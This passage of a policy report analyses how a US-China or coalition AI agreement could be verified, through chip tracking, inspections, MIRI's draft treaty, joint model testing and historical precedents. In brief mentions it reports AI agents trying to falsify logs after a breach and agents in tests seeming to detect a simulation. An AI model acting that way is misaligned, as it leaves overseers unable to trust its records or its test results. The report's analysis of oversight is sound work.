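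Promises to report incidents depend first on domestic law. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents before they could agree when to notify each other. Both governments would also need technical staff. He expects one trigger for notification to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

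To prove that a government had failed to report an incident, the other side would have to show that the incident happened, whose model caused it and when the developer knew. The victim can often show that it happened. Logs might establish the other two points, but VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to falsify logs. An agreement would therefore have to require developers to keep copies of their logs where their agents cannot reach them.

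### The size of a large training run

A modern AI chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, five times California's threshold, would therefore take 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds. Finishing it in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would require about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 200 megawatts.

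A site of that size needs large buildings, cooling plant and heavy power lines, all of which a satellite can photograph. But the photographs do not show whether the chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. A developer that wanted to hide the run could also make it harder to see:

| Version of the run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW |
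| One site, a full year | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| 29 sites, 100 days | 5,000 at each | 7 MW at each |
| One site, 100 days, after three years of better methods | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

The third version assumes, optimistically for today, that the sites can work together without losing efficiency. The last version uses an estimate, cited in MIRI's treaty proposal, that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match the original model with a twenty-seventh of the operations. Satellites would still find the largest projects, but they could miss the training of a model as capable as one that once needed 200 megawatts.

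### The methods on offer

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Where the registered chips are | The size and location of a country's computing power | No international register; American bills would require tracking of exported chips |
| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site holds and whether they stay there | The site's layout and equipment | Feasible now, but no agreement provides for it |
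| Satellites and power data | That a large site exists and roughly how much it could compute | Little that a rival cannot already see | Available, but only as a supplement |
| Records kept by chips | Which programs the chips ran | Models, data and code, if the security fails | Basic security features exist; a system that could withstand a hostile state does not |
| Network taps and sensors at the site | Whether the chips' activity matches the declaration | The same, if the devices leak | Proposed |
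| Embedded evaluators | How a developer trains and tests its models | Almost everything the developer knows | Anthropic has promised access; no scheme between governments |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false declarations and unreported incidents | Whatever the person knows | Some domestic legal protection; no US-China programme |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would record the chips as they left the factory, count them again at the data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. Chips that companies have already bought are a problem because someone would have to find them. A register would also have to include Chinese factories. Trump said in November that "China makes chips too", according to NPR.

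A chip could also report its location. A server sends it a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server in Singapore cannot get a reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, in less than 38 milliseconds. A faster reply would show that the chip was closer than Shanghai. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

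American lawmakers want to use location tracking to enforce export controls on chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes it as a key proposal against large-scale chip smuggling. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's annual defence bill contains a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The United States could impose this requirement without China's agreement. Tracking would help it catch smugglers by showing where the chips were, but it would not show how they were being used.

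### Checking what the chips compute

One approach, similar to financial accounting, is to account for how a site's chips were used. The 145,000 chips in the example provide 14.5 million chip-days over 100 days. Even if the verifier can account for 14 million of them, or more than 96%, the remaining half a million allow 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the audit could still miss a dangerous model.

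A verifier might check the accounts by rerunning samples of the declared work and comparing the results. This needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, and none exists. Power readings reveal less about the code, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings could reliably identify the kind of work if a state tried to disguise it.

Chips could instead keep their own records. Some already have a feature that lets them start only with approved software, and another, Confidential Computing, that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a chip could sign a record of everything it ran, and an approved program could check the record without showing it to an inspector. But American and Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust records signed by chips made in the other country. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among this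 method's severe security problems.

External devices could avoid some of this mistrust, because both governments could examine them before installation. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and a verifier could compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each AI chip, and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. They are also hopeful about a simpler measure, in which 128 chips have fast links to one another but the group has only a slow link to the outside. The group could still send out written answers, but it could not exchange training updates with other groups quickly enough to take part in a large training run. Checking this would require physical inspection but no access to code.

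Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but their working paper has not been peer reviewed. They warn that a cheater could probably get around the chip-based methods and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also say most of the methods they describe need years of development.

An agreement would be possible without these tools, but it would be more disruptive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. The argument makes sense, because an idle site is much easier to check than a busy one, but few governments would agree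 to switch off computers that hospitals, banks and other businesses use every day.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement that requires both sides to declare large training runs in advance but does not limit them. This asks less of them than a cap and could reduce the risk of strategic surprise. However, better AI analysis would help inspectors learn things they were not meant to learn as well as detect cheating, which would sharpen the conflict between transparency and security. For example, a few months of power readings might reveal how efficiently a rival trains its models. The side that expects a lasting lead also has little reason to give any warning.

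Interest in verification has grown on both sides. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, argued that verification could allow more cooperation on risks that cross borders. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on tools for agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also want it to extend the American lead over China, partly as leverage in negotiations, but doing so may make Beijing less willing to cooperate on the tools.

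### Evidence from people

Secret AI projects need skilled staff, any of whom might report the project. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as the methods governments could use soonest, since none needs new technology. Nobody knows how well these methods would work. A project with thousands of employees is hard to keep secret, but a small group of loyal employees might manage it. An employee who reported a Chinese state project to foreigners could face a long prison sentence or worse, so a whistleblower programme would need to offer a safe way to report and perhaps a new home abroad for the employee's family.

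Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If each of these three had an independent 20% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 - 0.8^3, or about 49%. With six such methods, it would be 74%. In the earlier race game, 49% would deter cheating with the original payoffs, but even 74% would not with the larger prize. These figures are probably too high, because a government that silences whistleblowers will also coach its staff for interviews.

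The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could learn more than any outside inspector. They could watch developers choose training methods, read internal test results and ask why a model had behaved strangely. This makes them the best available check on whether a company tests its models honestly, and also the most intrusive. Anthropic can offer such access to evaluators who work under American contracts and secrecy laws. Washington is very unlikely to allow a Chinese official the same access, and Beijing is very unlikely to let an American into DeepSeek. A US-China agreement would more likely have each country appoint its own evaluators, so each government would have to trust the other's evaluators.

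### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a verified agreement is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains draft treaty articles with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues summarise it in a conference paper with the same title. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building it with present methods could lead to human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it until it can be made safe, which could take decades.

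Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that any other country could join. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. This is very strict, since the ban would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. According to the proposal, these numbers are guesses that need further study.

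The verification scheme would begin with finding the world's AI chips through company reports, supply records, power data and intelligence work. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed secure devices to monitor them instead. Countries that broke the treaty or refused to join could face sanctions and eventually stronger measures to stop their projects.

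The limits are set this low to catch small clusters. At the speed used in the earlier example, about 290 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 100 days. They would draw about 0.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building, so satellites would be of little help in finding them. A group of 16 chips would need about five years to do the same work. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, after three years those 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days.

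For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and they propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research limits are also much harder to verify than chip limits, since a researcher can work out an idea on a whiteboard.

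Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring powers. They expect the alternative to be worse, but readers who think extinction is much less likely may find these drawbacks too great. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree, so they suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

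Even under this plan, an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would not last. The paper predicts that without worldwide enforcement, the next most advanced developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. It argues that the two powers could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join, but other governments would still have to apply the limits at home.

### The same test, different results

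Bessent has named sharing test methods as an American aim for the dialogue with China. Although this sounds easier than inspecting data centres, a group of mostly democratic countries has found it hard to get the same result from the same test. Governments founded the group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

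China is not a member and did not take part in any of the network's three joint testing exercises. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the association's main task was to represent China abroad, and that in June 2025 it did not seem set up to test frontier models itself. This is a problem for proposals, such as Andrade's, that would have the association define the dangerous capabilities.

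In a pilot exercise in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts gave the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school mathematics questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had extracted the answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If the test had measured a dangerous skill and all three countries had banned models scoring above 92%, Singapore would at first have allowed the model and the other two would have banned it.

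On a reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team scored it at 73.3. The American score was higher because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. Under a treaty, each government might have a reason to put less effort into getting its model to perform well, because a model that does badly on a test for dangerous skills looks safer.

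*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise involved AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers gave two open models 79 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the tasks, and the other model did so in 39. The number of attempts therefore greatly affects whether testers see a model succeed. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

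The tests had faults. Keyword searches found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist. In a separate set of tasks on fraud and data leaks, AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans but were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, which would complicate a shared US-China test. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may not predict how they would act outside it.

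The American institute did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the third used its version of one hacking test. It remains active in the network. According to NIST (2026), it hosted members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss good practice in automated testing.

The network published its first guide in July 2026 (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). In it, the network recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way but adapt their instructions to each model when measuring the most it can do. The guide doesn't cover many of the tests that matter most for dangerous AI, including tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do a harmful task. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

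Tests for biological and cyber risks are also hard to share safely. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold sensitive biological and cyber data, since criminals could misuse them and developers could train models on the questions. China could not check the results if the United States kept its biological tests secret, but sharing them might give China dangerous information. Confidential Computing could let a secret test run on a secret model and reveal only the score, but Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

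### What a coalition could check without new technology

Coalition members would need much less of this technology to check their own companies. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access to a model, and fine a company that refuses. Courts can order witnesses to testify and punish them for lying, and a whistleblower has better legal protection than an informant in a foreign state project. The AI Office can also do some testing itself. It was one of three network members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

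A market-access condition also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under a US-China agreement, a government that suspects a breach must find evidence in its rival's territory. A coalition can refuse to admit a model until its developer, whether Chinese or American, proves that it meets the rules. The developer might still lie, but an auditor could ask for training records and reject the application if they were incomplete.

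Audits have weaknesses that courts cannot fully correct. OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry into the July breach, so auditors need access that the company cannot restrict. A court case can take years, which is too long to stop an open-weight model from spreading. The members would also have to agree on their tests, because a developer that passed in one country and failed in another would have strong grounds for appeal. The EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations to be reproducible.

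Rules based on training compute would be hard to check, even for models on sale in the coalition. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the pieces of text in the training data. Regulators can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but they cannot directly count the tokens its developer used. If a model uses a trillion parameters for each token, training it on one trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Training it on ten trillion would take 6 × 10^25, which is well above it. The coalition could avoid this problem by basing its rules on models' capabilities, which it can test itself.

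Market rules give a coalition no information about a model that a Chinese developer trains and uses only inside China. To learn about such a model, the coalition would have to rely on satellites, informants and chip records, and it would have no right to send inspectors without an agreement with Beijing.

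## Historical cases: rules enforced through access to markets and supplies

A coalition of democracies would need companies and governments outside it to follow rules they had never accepted. Groups of states have tried to get outsiders to follow their rules on refrigerants, personal data, airline emissions, military technology and nuclear equipment. Some outsiders complied or joined, and others forced the group to back down. The successes are often hard to explain, because the outsiders usually had their own reasons to do what the group wanted.

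### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. Members later moved the deadline for a complete phase-out up to the end of 1995.

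Countries outside the Protocol could have taken over the production that members gave up. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* tried to prevent this with restrictions on trade:

1. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, so by January 1990.
2. Developing countries in the Protocol could not export the chemicals to non-members from 1993. An amendment extended this ban to all members.
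3. Members would list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers, and stop importing them from non-members.
4. Members would consider a similar ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards.

A non-member could go on trading without signing the Protocol if it kept to the Protocol's limits and submitted data to prove its compliance. Amodei's plan for chips gives Chinese developers no similar way to avoid restrictions by changing their conduct.

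Members never imposed the fourth restriction. A panel of experts concluded in 1993 that finding traces of CFCs in finished goods would cost far more than it was worth, and that some goods would carry no trace. A coalition that tried to ban products made with an untested AI model would face the same problem, since nobody can reliably tell which model was used to write a program or design a drug.

Membership had reached 163 countries by September 1997, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes South Korea as perhaps the most important example of a country that joined because of the trade clauses. South Korea was expanding its own production of the chemicals, from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion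 of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its sales to America and Europe. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the members dropped the idea of banning goods made with CFCs, so that part of the threat may have worked without taking effect.

Trade restrictions alone did not bring in the largest developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, and India and China said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. At a meeting in London that year, members created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million set aside for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply, so joining demanded little of China at first. Its consumption of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, nearly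 doubled between 1986 and 1994, which the Protocol allowed.

New technology made the agreement cheaper for everyone. American companies had argued that no affordable alternatives existed. But in October 1986, almost a year before the signing, the chemical company DuPont announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Many users found they needed no similar chemical at all. Electronics companies, for example, redesigned their production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

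The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade measures, the money and the other incentives. It suggests a plausible sequence in which the fund brought in India and China, which together had nearly 40% of the world's population, and the remaining outsiders then had so few trading partners left that staying out was hardly viable. In a 1996 study of the trade clauses, Duncan Brack judged that they contributed significantly to attracting members.

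Some statistical evidence from later years supports the idea that governments join environmental treaties to protect their trade. In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) found that countries ratified amendments to the Protocol sooner when they had signed more regional trade agreements, especially agreements with clauses on ozone. They did not test Article 4 itself, and they note that few rigorous studies of the Protocol's effects exist.

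Unlike a coalition of democracies, the ozone coalition also included the West's main rival from the start. The Soviet Union ratified the Protocol in 1988, before it took effect. Violations could also be detected from abroad, whereas a secretly trained AI model would give off nothing that a foreign station could measure. When someone in eastern China began making the banned chemical CFC-11 again in the 2010s, monitoring stations in neighbouring countries detected it in the air.

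### The Brussels effect

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, wherever the company is based. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion.

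The legal scholar Anu Bradford had already given a name to the spread of European rules through trade. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU could change the conduct of companies around the world without treaties or the help of other governments. Her theory has five conditions:

1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
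3. Its lawmakers want rules stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules protect people who stay where they are, such as consumers. Investors can move their money to escape a rule on finance, but a company cannot move Europe's consumers.
5. The company cannot easily follow one set of rules in Europe and another elsewhere, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

The last condition determines whether people outside Europe benefit. Suppose that applying European standards to all its customers would cost a company 3 a year in lost business elsewhere, while running two separate systems would cost it 5. The company will apply the European standards everywhere. If the lost business rises to 8, it will run two systems.

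Companies reacted to the GDPR in different ways. Microsoft offered the main European rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which kept those users outside the new law. Several American newspapers blocked readers in Europe.

Systematic studies have also found mixed results. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Christian Peukert and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. It found that websites sharply cut their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, including websites the law did not cover. Some websites outside the law may have followed because their suppliers changed, or because they were unsure whether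 the law applied to them. *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), by Jens Frankenreiter, compared privacy policies and found that many American online services promised more to their European users than to their American ones. Companies can easily vary privacy promises by region because they can show different terms to different visitors.

Foreign parliaments have also adopted European rules. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, cites a study that found strong signs of European-style privacy standards in countries outside Europe, whose governments wanted to keep access to the European market. The EU encourages this by letting personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, which by 2021 included Japan and South Korea. ITIF sides with critics who call the practice coercive because the people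 affected have no vote on the rules. Ryan made a similar complaint about Amodei's coalition.

The more a region's AI rules affect training, the further their effects are likely to spread beyond that region. An AI developer could easily file incident reports only in Europe, or add a filter only for European users. But if a European rule led it to remove dangerous biological data before training, it would probably train one model for the whole world, because a second training run would be very expensive.

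### The charge on foreign airlines

From 1 January 2012, the EU required airlines to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to, from and within its territory. The rule covered the entire flight, including the hours a plane from Beijing spent over China and Russia. The cost was small because airlines received most of the permits free. *Aviation and the EU ETS* (2013), by the British campaign group Sandbag, puts the cost to Ryanair at €0.13 per passenger. Long flights would have cost more, but any large airline could have afforded the permits to keep its European routes, so the threat of losing market access should have made foreign airlines comply.

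According to Sandbag, Korean Air and the American cargo airline FedEx complied with the EU emissions trading scheme in its full original form. Resistance came mainly from governments. In December 2011, the EU's highest court rejected a challenge by American and Canadian airlines and ruled that the scheme was compatible with international law. According to *EU ETS Stop the Clock* (2013), by the international law firm HFW, that ruling escalated the dispute. In early February 2012, China ordered its airlines not to comply, the trade publication FlightGlobal reported.

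Later that month more than 20 countries met in Moscow to plan a joint response. FIIA's *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions* names Brazil, China, India, Japan, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the United States among them. They listed possible countermeasures, including a World Trade Organization case, bans on taking part in the scheme, and extra charges on European airlines. FlightGlobal adds that Russia might have withdrawn permission for European airlines to fly over Siberia, which would have lengthened their routes to East Asia. The European aircraft maker Airbus complained that China was holding up orders for its planes.

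On 12 November 2012 the European Commission announced that it would "stop the clock" for a year on requiring emissions permits for flights to and from countries outside the EU. Airlines still needed permits for flights within the EU, as CAPA's *EU calls one-year freeze on EU ETS for aviation* (2012) reports. President Obama signed a law against compliance shortly afterwards, although the EU had already suspended the part that Congress objected to.

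The Commission said it was responding to progress at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Retaliation is a more convincing explanation for most of the retreat, since ICAO had agreed only to keep working on the subject. The EU's pressure may still have helped bring about the global scheme ICAO adopted in 2016, under which airlines pay to offset the growth in their emissions. The scheme is much weaker than the European rule, and the EU has repeatedly extended its exemption for most long-distance flights.

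A developer may likewise want to comply with a coalition's AI rules but be forbidden to by its own government, a possibility the earlier examples based on profits left out. A Chinese company with a large European business might be willing to give its test results to the EU's AI Office, but Beijing could treat those results as state secrets. Washington could threaten tariffs on European cars on behalf of American developers that had already decided to comply. In the airline dispute, both governments opposed the EU at the same time.

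### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

A coalition can also control supplies. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their bans on strategic exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes CoCom as an informal organisation. Officials in Paris agreed on lists of goods, and each government applied them under its own law. One list covered weapons, another nuclear equipment and a third "dual-use" civilian goods with military applications, such as computers.

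CoCom members argued constantly about the dual-use list but seldom about weapons or nuclear equipment. According to the 1984 article *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, the United States controlled a third more items than CoCom required. American executives complained that laxer European enforcement cost them millions of dollars in orders, while some European companies avoided American technology because the licences took so long to get. Frontier AI is a dual-use technology, so a coalition of democracies should expect similar disputes.

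The worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology. European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they backed their companies. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, but the confrontation still overshadowed CoCom's meeting in 1983, according to the US National Academies.

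Companies also cheated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, provided computers and software. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* gives conflicting accounts of how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of another Japanese company tried to blackmail his colleagues and eventually reported the sale to CoCom. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, but Congress responded by banning imports from both companies for three years.

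It is uncertain whether the controls weakened the Soviet armed forces. *Export Controls Make Global Trading Difficult* (2006), an article from the aviation news service AIN, says that the system worked reasonably well and that the West kept its lead in radars and jet engines throughout the Cold War. But the Soviet Union might have lagged anyway, because its planned economy was poor at turning research into reliable products. It also stole much Western technology and developed its own guidance systems and machine tools. The article makes no comparison that would separate the effect of the controls from these other factors.

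For most of its existence, CoCom did not try to make the Soviet bloc follow any rule. A communist government could not get access to Western computers by behaving better, unless it changed sides. CoCom did relax its controls on China in the 1980s, because the West had come to see China as a counterweight to Moscow. It offered a clearer bargain only at the end, when it took Hungary off its list of targets in 1992 after Hungary had set up its own export controls.

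CoCom also had an easier task than a similar group would have today. The Soviet bloc traded relatively little with the West, while China is deeply integrated into the world economy, as Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* points out. The commentary concludes that American controls on China will not be enough without a new CoCom with effective enforcement. Like CoCom's controls, today's chip controls are meant to deny technology to a rival.

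### A supply group that included the rival

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to stop exporters from selling sensitive technology. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, decided to bring the main exporters together in secret. The seven founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

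The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces the negotiations. Kissinger's advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should take part from the outset. It exported little nuclear technology at the time but could have become a major supplier.

France, an ally, was harder to persuade. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not want to join what poorer countries might call a cartel. West Germany would not take part without France, and the Americans expected that Japan would not either. Kissinger therefore accepted France's conditions that the group decide by consensus, meet confidentially and leave existing contracts alone.

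The group accepted weaker rules to keep its members united. Under the guidelines of 1975, a buyer had to accept international inspection of what it bought and promise not to use it for explosives. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those they had built themselves, but France refused. The guidelines were not legally binding. They also omitted dual-use equipment, such as industrial inverters, which can power machines for enriching uranium. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that a Pakistani network was trying to buy these inverters.

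Disagreements stopped the group's meetings in 1978. It resumed them only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and then adopted the stricter rule on inspections. It later made an exception for India, the country whose test had led to the group's creation. The National Security Archive still regards the group as an important and lasting part of the system against nuclear proliferation.

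 The group now has 48 members, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, and they include both Russia and China.

As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Washington and Moscow could cooperate because the controls were aimed at third countries.

### Conditions for success

| | Ozone | Data protection | Airline emissions | CoCom | Nuclear suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market or scarce supply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for advanced technology | Yes |
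| Few alternatives for outsiders | Yes, for exporters to rich countries | Yes, for companies with many European users | Yes, for airlines flying to Europe | Partly; they could steal technology or develop it | Partly; they could build or smuggle equipment |
| Hard to split by region | Partly | Partly | No; airlines could count emissions route by route | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Unity | Strong | Strong, through one law | Weakened by threats to European companies | Frequent disputes over dual-use goods | Achieved by weakening the rules |
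| Offer to those who complied or joined | Money, extra time, technology and trade | Market access and free flow of data | Exemptions for flights from countries with equivalent measures | Almost none until the end | Nuclear supplies for peaceful use |
| Result | Universal membership and a near-total phase-out | Wide compliance in Europe, uneven effects elsewhere | Suspended for most foreign flights | Some delay, of uncertain size | Harder access, with serious gaps |

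Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and famous cases may not be typical. A large market is not enough to enforce a rule, since Europe's market was as valuable to airlines in 2012 as to internet companies in 2018. The two disputes differed more in what foreign governments were prepared to do. The US government disliked parts of the GDPR but never ordered American companies to disobey it.

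AI coalitions may neglect the offer to outsiders more than any other condition. India and China joined the ozone agreement after its members promised money, and the nuclear suppliers sold reactors to countries that accepted inspection. A coalition of democracies could offer tested models, computing power or help with cyber defence to any country that adopted its rules. "Chips for Peace" includes such an offer, and Amodei's plan includes a less direct one.

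Substitutes could help a coalition or undermine it. Safe replacements for CFCs made it cheaper for countries to comply, but a capable open-weight model from outside the coalition makes it easier for users to do without compliant models. A coalition therefore has an interest in ensuring that its members' tested models are good and affordable.

A US-China agreement could remove the obstacle that defeated the EU in 2012. If Washington and Beijing each promised not to punish their companies for obeying another country's safety rules, a coalition could deal with those companies directly. Such a promise would be easy to verify, because a government that ordered its companies to defy a foreign regulator could not keep the order secret for long. But both governments would have to accept foreign influence over an industry they regard as vital to national power.

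## Current measurements: the leverage democracies hold over AI developers

A coalition can put pressure on an AI developer through the developer's customers or suppliers. The amount of pressure depends heavily on the company and on whether the United States takes part. The figures are incomplete because most frontier developers are private companies that do not publish where their sales come from.

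### Where developers earn their revenue

The best figures are Anthropic's, because the company had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a copy of the confidential filing, reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. Almost two thirds came from the United States, leaving a little over $1.5 billion from all other countries. Revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). If the American share stayed the same, foreign customers paid about $5.4 billion in those six months.

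Anthropic's half-year foreign sales are an upper limit on the sales that a coalition without the United States could threaten, since they include sales in countries that would never join. If the coalition's tests and audits cost Anthropic $100 million, that would be less than 2% of those sales, and the company would almost certainly pay. But it might refuse to follow a rule that made it hold back a profitable model everywhere, because the American sales it lost could exceed all its foreign sales.

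A coalition of middle powers would include many of Claude's users but account for a much smaller share of Anthropic's revenue. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But subscriptions brought in only $789 million that year, about 17% of revenue, and most of the rest came from customers who pay by usage.

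By early 2026, Anthropic had also committed to spend more than $417 billion on computing over the long term, which makes it harder to give up paying customers. Amazon and Google handled 47% of its 2025 sales through their cloud services, so a regulator could reach almost half of those sales through two companies with offices and assets in Europe.

Other companies' figures are less direct. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned 49% of its 2024 revenue in the United States and 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, based on customers' addresses. Most of that revenue came from advertising, but a company with so much business in Europe has a strong reason to keep its AI products legal there. OpenAI has published no comparable breakdown.

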